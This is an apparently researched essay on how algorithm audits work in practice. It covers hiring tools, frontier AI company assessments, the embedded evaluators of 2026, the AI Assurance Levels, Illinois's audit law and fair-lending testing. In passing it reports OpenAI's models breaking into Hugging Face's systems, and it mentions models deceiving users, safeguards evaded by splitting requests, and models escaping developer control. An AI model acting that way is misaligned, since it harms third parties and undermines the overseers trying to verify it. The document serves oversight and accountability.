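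| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies from the original audit had improved a great deal, and two of them now did far better than Amazon and Kairos. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that publicly naming a company can make it fix a problem. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The companies also knew which kind of test they had failed. A lower error rate on the same photographs doesn't establish that the systems worked equally well on security footage, or that anyone should use them there.

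*Gender Shades* compared named competitors on one test, so reporters could see at once which had done worst, and the researchers could repeat the test a year later. New York's audits lack these advantages. Employers there publish their own tables, often under obscure headings, and nobody ranks the results against each other.

Gerchick and colleagues tried to follow New York's audits over time, but of the 25 reports they found from 2023, they could find a 2024 successor for only 13. The other employers might have skipped the audit, hidden it or stopped using the tool. Almost all of the 13 pairs used the same auditor and the same type of data in both years, which should have made them easier to compare. But some of the second audits appeared to use data from the same period as the first, so they could not have shown whether the tool had since been fixed. Without version numbers, the researchers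 also couldn't tell whether a ratio had improved because the vendor had changed the software or because different people had applied.

Other audits have had mixed results. HireVue changed its scoring after ORCAA's audit, but Pornhub's auditor found the same failure two years in a row, and most of the auditors surveyed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues had seen clients ignore their recommendations. These cases are too different to be combined into an estimate of how often companies fix the problems auditors find, but they show that a company may leave a problem unfixed even after paying an auditor to find it.

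Some employers in New York seem to have responded by giving up the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported similar caution. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to bring change by prompting employers to consider what their tools do and whether they need them. Dropping the tools would reduce algorithmic bias, but it could increase discrimination overall if the recruiters who take over are more biased than the software.

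### Whether compulsory publication makes companies look less hard

A company that must publish whatever an audit finds has a reason to find as little as possible, so a private audit might be more honest.

The financial incentives support this objection. Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer could be fined at most $547,500 for a year of non-compliance, at $1,500 a day, although the law doesn't say whether each tool or applicant counts separately. They argue that a discrimination case can cost much more, but the case they cite was settled for $365,000, which is less than that maximum fine. In that case, the tutoring company iTutorGroup had automatically rejected older applicants. The likelihood of each cost also matters. Suppose an employer that withholds a bad audit has a 1 in 100 chance of a $500,000 fine, while publishing it would add a 1 in 20 chance of a $365,000 settlement.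 The expected cost is $5,000 for withholding the audit and $18,250 for publishing it, so an employer that cared only about money would withhold it.

Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though it may have stopped using the tool. But more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers do publish some unflattering results.

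Employers also seem to do no more than the law requires. Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the required sex and race categories, and left out age and disability. An employer that checked these voluntarily would have taken on more legal risk for no reward.

But companies also avoid looking for problems when nobody makes them publish. Legal fears narrowed the pymetrics audit, for example, even though it was voluntary. A plaintiff might use an audit's findings in court whether or not the company posts them on a website. A compulsory audit at least makes a covered employer do a basic calculation that it might otherwise avoid. The objection is therefore stronger against relying on publication to encourage extra tests than against publishing the results of a required minimum.

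Employers' incentives may also be changing, because the federal government is retreating from cases based on unequal results. Employers that publish a low ratio have less to fear from federal regulators, though they can still face private lawsuits and state or city agencies. But the retreat also makes publication less useful, because supporters of the law had counted partly on federal enforcement to make employers act on bad results.

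A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 will require employers to tell applicants and workers about automated tools, but not to audit them. Cunningham and Witt explain that courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. Employers therefore have a reason to test thoroughly, since a good record could help them in court, but an employer that finds a problem can keep the results to itself unless someone sues.

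## Outside assessment of the companies building the most capable AI

New York's law requires employers to commission an audit and specifies the formula to use. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly decided for themselves whether to allow outside assessment, what to show assessors and what to publish. That began to change in 2026. Several chief executives promised outside assessors much deeper access, Illinois passed a law requiring yearly audits, and six companies agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor.

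*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, is the fullest account of how, up to December 2025, outsiders assessed the companies building the most capable AI. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models. They know the work well, but their employers would benefit if companies commissioned more of it.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

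Model testers examine what a model can do or tends to do. They might ask a new model to write code for breaking into a computer, or check whether it deceives its users. Auditors of a company's safety practices check whether the company has its models under control, for example by asking who can copy a model's files, who decided to release it, and whether staff followed the company's rules when releasing it.

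Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" as using non-public information to check a company's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. In January 2026 they wrote that such auditing did not exist yet; outsiders were mostly testing models.

A favourable test result can be accurate and still give the wrong impression of the company. The public version of a model may have strong safeguards while staff use a more powerful version with fewer. The company may relax a filter or connect the model to new tools a week after the test. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still help someone who splits the task into harmless-looking pieces and sends them from several accounts. Anyone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the company's safeguards.

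Auditing only a company's procedures would not be enough, because staff could follow every rule and still release a dangerous model if their tests were poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

### Who tests the models and under what conditions

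Most outside testers work for small non-profits or government institutes. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people do this work full time. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff and METR between 21 and 50, while Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Many organisations specialise. Apollo mainly tests whether AI models deceive, and SecureBio mainly tests whether they can help with biological weapons.

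Testers focus on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception. They seldom examine how a company makes decisions, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

Testers rarely get more than a few weeks, and often get only days. They lose some of that time to practical problems, such as limits on how many questions they can send or software faults that appear only after hours of testing. Sometimes the company updates the model halfway through, which makes the earlier results useless.

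Most testers have only black-box access, with the limits that Casper, Ezell and colleagues described. A few have received a version of the model without its usual safeguards, or examples of the reasoning it writes out before answering. Companies often won't promise to keep the test questions out of future models' training data, so a later model might do well on the test because it has already seen the questions.

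The companies describe outside testing as an addition to their own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that outside assessments may help "in appropriate contexts" to confirm safety claims, add independence and supply missing expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) goes further, calling independent evaluations critical to safety. But companies do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards, and found that 68 per cent were internal.

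Who approves the published text depends on the contract, which is usually confidential. Brundage and colleagues found that developers have substantial influence over what assessors publish and when. Some system cards mention outside testers without naming them, and Google DeepMind usually doesn't name them. METR had a better arrangement for one safety document, which let it read the full version and tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

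### The first assessments inside the companies

In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic examining part of its internal safety systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first "embedded" assessment of a frontier company. In such assessments, outsiders usually work in the company's offices and have access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's.

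METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI in July and August to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

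In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised employee-like access too, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to sign the agreements, but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise because they don't give the assessors an employee's level of access. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way of meeting its commitments to the White House and didn't mention the promise. It called them a first phase, so broader access may follow.

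Assessors with employee-like access could still be prevented from publishing most of what they see if their agreement with the company doesn't give them control of the report. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the company be able to review a draft and remove sensitive information, but that the evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

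Readers of these assessments need to know how much work supports a reassuring conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, whatever it is. An auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time | Evidence the auditor needs | What the auditor could still miss |
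|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box tests of several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff; the company's written statements | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of important systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
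| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision and interview all relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the computer hardware, unannounced inspections and several separately chosen audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

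At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says without verifying it. A typical conclusion might be that three weeks of tests found no evidence that one system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Readers would learn very little from it about the company's other systems.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence. They repeat some of the company's own tests, which could reveal whether it published only its best results. They also check that the model they tested is the one the public is using.

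At AAL-3, auditors can examine the whole company, but when the stakes are very high, the result might not convince someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity. AAL-4 is meant to convince even that person. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

They estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels might cost several million dollars a year, though nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit. They describe these figures as very uncertain.

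In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 could be feasible by mid-2026.

The on-site assessments of 2026 don't fit neatly into this scheme. Their access went beyond AAL-1 in some ways, but AAL-2 requires months of work across several parts of a company, and METR had one person at Anthropic for three weeks. A single number combines time, access and independence, which may not improve together, so readers would still need to know the details of each.

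### What happens when the company pays

Assessors rely on charitable donations and payments from AI companies. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders appeared repeatedly, and that some developers had funded organisations that helped to evaluate them. The paper covers only funding that evaluators and funders disclosed.

Brundage and colleagues see a risk, common in auditing, that auditors who compete for clients will become lenient. The risk may be greater with frontier AI because so few companies build it. An auditor who loses OpenAI as a client has lost a large part of the market, while an auditor of hiring software can look for another client among thousands of employers.

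METR can't test an unreleased model unless the company provides it, so even an assessor that takes no payment may worry about losing access to the next one. Brundage and colleagues warn that this worry could lead assessors to soften a critical conclusion.

The paper considers several other sources of money for audits, including insurers, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Two of the co-authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI, so they have an interest in this option. The paper doesn't recommend any one model, since there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work, but at AAL-3 it would require money from someone other than the auditee.

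### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An assessor's independence matters less if the company ignores the findings. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for signs that companies had responded to outside findings. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

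Most of these findings did not call for a response. The researchers picked out 211 adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might be credible safety hazards under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of the findings they examined, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk.

They then looked for the company's response to each finding. A response counted only if the company had publicly described a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent.

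Companies may have ignored fewer than 86 per cent of the risks. They may have fixed some problems without announcing it, announced fixes without crediting the outsiders, or repaired faults before the report came out. If they had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the share left alone would be 43 per cent. Some of the findings may also have been wrong, and a company that disagreed with an academic's test would have had no reason to change its model.

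The true figure could therefore be much lower than 86 per cent. But assurance is supposed to show outsiders whether a company has reduced a significant risk, and in most of these cases they can't tell. A company that had fixed the problem could usually say so, although it might have to leave out details that would help an attacker.

The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those led to binding action.

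### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside an executive order on what it calls "super intelligence". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

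The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
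| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is complying |

The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. The value of the audit would depend on what the contract allowed the auditor to see and publish. A company could fulfil a promise to hire an auditor with either an AAL-1 test of one model or a year-long examination of the whole company.

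The auditors are due a month before the companies' minimum standards for technical controls, so at first they may have little to audit those controls against. They could still use the time to learn how the companies work, and they might notice that a proposed standard is too vague to check.

### What Illinois requires

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York already had laws on frontier AI, but neither required a yearly compliance audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later. It applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

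The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes developers must consider include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and a model that escapes its developer's control.

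Each year, an auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties. This is an audit of the company's practices, and the auditor doesn't have to test a model. The rules for the audit are fairly detailed:

- *Independence* - Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- *Competence* - The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience of working with experts in frontier AI safety.
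- *Access* - The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that they read it on site and restrict note-taking.
- *Report* - The auditor must describe any important failures to comply, assess internal controls, and disclose the methods used and any conflicts of interest.
- *Publication* - Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

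This gives auditors a legal right of access, which voluntary pledges do not. The developer still chooses the auditor. The text doesn't mention consulting, so it is unclear whether an auditor that also sells advice to the developer would have a forbidden "financial interest".

The developer also writes much of the standard it must meet, as platforms do under the Digital Services Act. Suppose its framework requires extra safeguards only once a model can design a biological weapon with almost no human help. A model just short of that threshold could be very dangerous, and the auditor could still report that the developer had followed its framework. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' existing frameworks often set the level of unacceptable risk very high.

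The developer also makes the redactions, and may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must give its reasons as far as those concerns allow. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and far less for the largest developers, so companies may worry more about bad publicity.

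### What California and Virginia have done

California has started by regulating AI auditors. Its governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law calls for a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards for "independent verification organizations". A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and gave evidence in support of both bills.

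According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 covered both audits of an AI system's compliance with state law and audits against an "advanced safety standard", which could be stricter than the law. The distinction matters because a compliance audit can't find much wrong if the law requires little.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators might consider in early 2027.

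Illinois will require audits but won't license the auditors. California will keep a register of auditors, though it has not so far required frontier developers to hire them. A developer covered by the Illinois law could choose a firm from California's register but doesn't have to.

### The dispute over who is independent

Many of the best-known assessors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of the research on AI safety. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that by September 2026 critics were attacking some evaluators for these ties while the White House and others discussed whom to trust.

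In one of the more detailed criticisms, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. He found the same people and donors in several of them. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and then worked for a charity that funds AI safety.

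These links can create different biases. An evaluator who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason to be gentle with it. A donor who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe may prefer alarming results, or may pay for tests of whether AI can help people make biological weapons and neglect tests for discrimination. Former employees may be too friendly with their old company, or may have left because they distrusted it. Because of the overlap, two favourable reports from different organisations may be less independent of each other than they look.

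The forum has a written standard for independence, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that it has large gaps. He says it doesn't cover recent employment at the company, past consulting or a pending job offer, and is lax about family and friends. It also allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

To illustrate this, he imagines a brother and sister who found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there. The example is deliberately absurd, and it shows what the standard would permit, not what any evaluator has done. A standard that can't exclude such an obvious conflict of interest will also be poor at excluding subtler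 ones.

Gyges (2026) makes a similar case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. He also thinks METR is too small for the job.

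Evaluators set out their own conditions in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories. The signatories call for evaluators that are not owned or governed by a frontier company, do no other significant business with one, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their conflicts of interest and the terms of their access. They also ask companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree publicly.

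These conditions are stricter than the terms of many commercial audits, including HireVue's, and they deal directly with ownership and payment. They do less about friendships and future jobs, which an evaluator can disclose but can't easily remove. METR deserves credit for being candid about its social ties, which allowed Gyges to make his argument. The field is so small that a rule excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might leave few people who could do the work.

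In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht objects that some of the people who evaluate models also campaign for laws that would require evaluations. He also thinks the present system rewards dramatic findings about dangerous abilities, because these attract the press and funders. He suggests that evaluators become ordinary, less mission-driven businesses, and that government institutes and civil society groups hire them and decide what they test. Such businesses would have less reason to campaign, but only if someone other than the AI companies paid them. Otherwise, the proposal would replace one conflict of interest with another.

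Commercial audit firms have a stake in this argument. In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, Desai (2026) criticised the White House accord under a headline about a "giant loophole" and asked, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, since Brundage and colleagues were still calling in January for a body to oversee frontier AI auditors. But Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers if companies had to use accredited firms. Accreditation would also not prove that a firm could audit frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues consider ordinary security audits well established, but say that methods for assessing AI-specific dangers are much less developed.

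Gyges's strongest point, which doesn't depend on anyone's friends or funding, is that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access whenever it liked. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. From 2028 the Illinois law will require large developers to give an auditor access every year, though they will still be able to choose a different auditor the next time.

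## Why practice falls short of the ideal

Similar weaknesses turn up in audits of hiring tools, DNA software, social media platforms and frontier AI. There are four main explanations. The field may be too young. The organisations that pay for audits may gain from weak ones. Organisations may adopt outward forms of compliance with a law until everyone treats those forms as what the law means. Or the ideal may be unclear, or require things that nobody can yet measure. If the field only needs time, policymakers can wait, but if clients prefer lenient auditors, waiting gives those auditors time to take over the market.

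### The field is young and will mature

One explanation is that algorithm auditors lack the shared training, tested methods and professional discipline of older professions, but will acquire them with experience. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compares AI development with medicine because the principles in many AI ethics statements closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. He argues that AI development lacks four things medicine has: common aims and fiduciary duties (duties to put someone else's interests first), a professional history with its own norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and strong ways of holding people accountable.

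The norms and methods could develop with time, but it is harder to see how a duty like the one a doctor owes a patient would. Someone who builds a loan model works for the bank, and another 50 years of experience would not make the applicant their client.

If practice falls short only because the field is young, it should be improving, and the oldest programmes should be the best. Deng and colleagues did find some improvement, with more dedicated jobs and routine testing from 2023 onwards. But the history of corporate ethics is less encouraging. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* (2025) describes a study of the 1994 Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies. Ethics codes, which are easy to adopt, were very common, but companies varied widely in how far they put theirs into practice. Ruster thinks much the same is true of AI 30 years later.

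### What 50 years of fair lending have produced

Lending is a better test because lenders have worked on this problem longer than anyone else. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending based on race, sex, age and other characteristics, and for most of the time since then, lenders have used algorithms to decide who gets credit. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and people at outside firms about how lenders check these algorithms.

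Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for fair lending. The team usually starts by rating a model's risk, which is higher the more directly the model affects customers. Staff then exclude race and other protected characteristics from the model's inputs and look for inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. Some lenders keep a red list of banned inputs, a yellow list of those that need more analysis and a green list of those with a clear link to creditworthiness.

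Lenders also test their riskiest models for unequal results, often with the same kind of impact ratio that New York uses. Outside mortgage lending, they generally don't have borrowers' self-reported race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, described this method in a 2014 paper, which many lenders took as permission to use it. New York's auditors aren't allowed to estimate race this way. The lenders' estimates are sometimes wrong, but they let lenders test models for which a New York auditor might have no data.

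If the results are unequal, staff may look for a "less discriminatory algorithm", which performs about as well as the original but has a smaller gap between groups. Most interviewees said their firms did this mainly by removing one input at a time and retraining the model. For a model with 30 inputs, they would build 30 versions, each with one input missing, and check whether any narrowed the gap without predicting repayment much less accurately. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2 per cent of the original.

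### What examinations add

The interviewees thought lenders did all this work mainly because regulators supervise them. Federal regulators examine lenders routinely, whether or not they suspect discrimination, and can tell a lender to correct a weakness before resorting to formal enforcement. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and that the lender worried more about an unpleasant examination than about being sued. Another interviewee had not seen regular bias testing in insurance and thought insurers would do it only if somebody required it.

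This counts against the view that the field only needs time, because insurance is an old industry. The federal law against employment discrimination, passed in 1964, is also older than the one on lending. But the EEOC, which enforces it, relies almost entirely on complaints, and Black and colleagues write that the basic level of testing they found at lenders is largely absent elsewhere. Employers have used algorithms for less time than lenders have, so time may explain some of the difference. The interviewees, however, mostly credited regulators rather than their profession's growing experience.

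### Where the lenders' programmes are still weak

Even at lenders, the fair lending team only gives advice. An engineer explained that an executive can decide a fairer model isn't worth the cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. Many model builders refuse to give up any performance. One interviewee had heard them object to a change of 0.000001 in a standard measure of predictive performance. Another pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 per cent before retraining it, and asked why they couldn't accept a similar loss to treat people more equally.

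The law also seems to place conflicting demands on lenders, who may not use race to make a decision but must also avoid unequal results that they can't justify. For fear of breaking the first rule, many lenders keep demographic data from the people who build the models, and some withhold the test results too. One engineer said the builders would be told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. The same fear discourages lenders from using newer methods of reducing bias, even though several interviewees said that removing one input at a time no longer works for complex models.

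Regulators have given little guidance on how to test. Some lenders took this as freedom to try better methods, while others did as little as they thought they could defend. One interviewee, who had worked as both an engineer and a regulator, described lenders that wanted a "credible performance" of searching for a fairer model. A lawyer's firm often didn't test ordinary models, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change. Firms mostly tested for discrimination by race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also protects other groups. Regulators' examinations are confidential, so the public learns very little about what they find.

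Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from a small lender or a state regulator, and two of the three lead researchers work for advocacy groups. Their study is good evidence that supervision gets lenders to do a lot of testing, but it did not measure whether loans became fairer, so it can't show how much discrimination the testing prevents.

### Clients who gain from weak audits

If auditors become lenient because they compete for clients who want a good result, audits should be weakest where the client chooses the auditor and nobody checks the work. They should improve when someone other than the client pays, as they did in the Indian trial of pollution auditors.

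In fair lending, examiners don't need the lender's business, and lenders work hard to satisfy them. Executives who are free to choose a slightly more profitable model over a fairer one often do. One interviewee said that nobody does this work "out of the good and kindness of their heart".

But profit can't explain why public bodies also produce weak assessments. The Dutch municipality that had no error rate for its welfare software had nothing to sell. Its staff may have gained by avoiding work or embarrassment, but if "gain" covers every reason for not doing a job properly, the explanation fits any weak audit and predicts nothing.

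People within an organisation also want different things, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out in its summary of research on why companies don't live up to their AI principles. At one lender, a lawyer tried to win colleagues over by asking whether they would want their grandmother to know what they were doing. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* that people who raise ethical problems at technology companies take a great personal risk, especially if they come from marginalised backgrounds. A company could therefore employ many people who want a rigorous audit and still not carry one out.

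### Forms that come to define the rule

Audits can also be weak without anyone wanting them to be. In *The Audit Society*, Power describes an "explosion" of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, when audits spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He traces this to political demands for accountability. Auditors need something they can check, so organisations create procedures and records, and the auditors may end up checking those instead of the work. For example, a hospital could keep perfect records of complaints and still treat its patients badly.

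The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how such procedures can change the law itself. She and two colleagues set out the process in *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999), using the example of grievance procedures for employees who think they have suffered discrimination:

1. A law forbids discrimination but leaves it unclear what employers have to do.
2. Personnel managers and other professionals recommend a grievance procedure.
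3. Employers adopt one, to save money and to show that they comply.
4. Courts start to treat the procedure as a sign that the employer is fair.

Employers end up helping to decide what the law requires of them, which Edelman called "legal endogeneity". This makes symbolic compliance much safer for an organisation, which can adopt the visible forms of compliance without changing its conduct.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions about employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges deferred more to employers' procedures, and eventually took the mere existence of a procedure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs had little power and when the judges had to rule on aspects of the organisation they could not observe.

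Both conditions seem likely in cases about hiring software. If the theory applies to algorithm audits, companies will adopt audits faster than they change their systems, and judges will come to accept the audits as proof of fairness. Some cases already hint at this. One court counted compliance with standards in favour of DNA software, although laboratories could meet the relevant standard with very limited tests. Some lenders defend unequal results by saying their methods are industry standard. If regulators accept this defence, the lenders have in effect set their own standard. Selbst has a similar worry about impact assessments that are formally complete but nearly empty.

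The main difficulty is that visible procedures sometimes work. An employer with a good grievance procedure may discriminate less, and a judge would then be right to give the procedure some weight. More deference from judges therefore doesn't by itself show that the law has become weaker. Power's thesis also went further than his evidence. In *The audit society - second thoughts* (2000), he wrote that many of the claims needed more empirical support, particularly to show that the growth of auditing wasn't just a British phenomenon. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he responds to later criticism by suggesting that researchers study how the trail of records kept for auditors shapes work inside organisations.

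### What record-keeping does to the work

In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the way organisations rearrange their work to produce records for people who hold them to account, and for the side effects. For example, a company might make its recruiters give a reason whenever they overrule the hiring software. Some recruiters might think harder about their decisions and others might pick the first reason on the menu every time, but an auditor would find complete records in both cases.

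The researchers surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who said they worked with algorithmic systems or managed them:

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It keeps records to comply with laws and regulations | 31% |
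| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| Employees changed their behaviour after it began | 22% |
| Employees tried to resist or evade it | 23% |
| The organisation has to record information it would prefer not to | 16% |

These answers support only a mild version of the theory. Most organisations used their records to run their systems, so the records weren't just for show. Of the 58 people who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 thought the changes were good, and some said colleagues had become more careful. But nearly a quarter had seen resistance or evasion. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets and changing it back after the audit. An auditor could have checked those records thoroughly and learned nothing about normal practice. This is a single anecdote, though people tend to hide evasion from their colleagues.

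The sample is weak. Chappidi and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and relied on participants' own descriptions of their experience. Most had worked in the field for five years or less. Even with a random sample of 100 people, the 23 per cent could be off by about eight percentage points in either direction, and this sample wasn't random. The questions were also about record-keeping in general, mostly for internal purposes, so the answers can't show how often companies do things just for show when audited, or test Edelman's claim about the courts.

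### An ideal that is unclear or hard to measure

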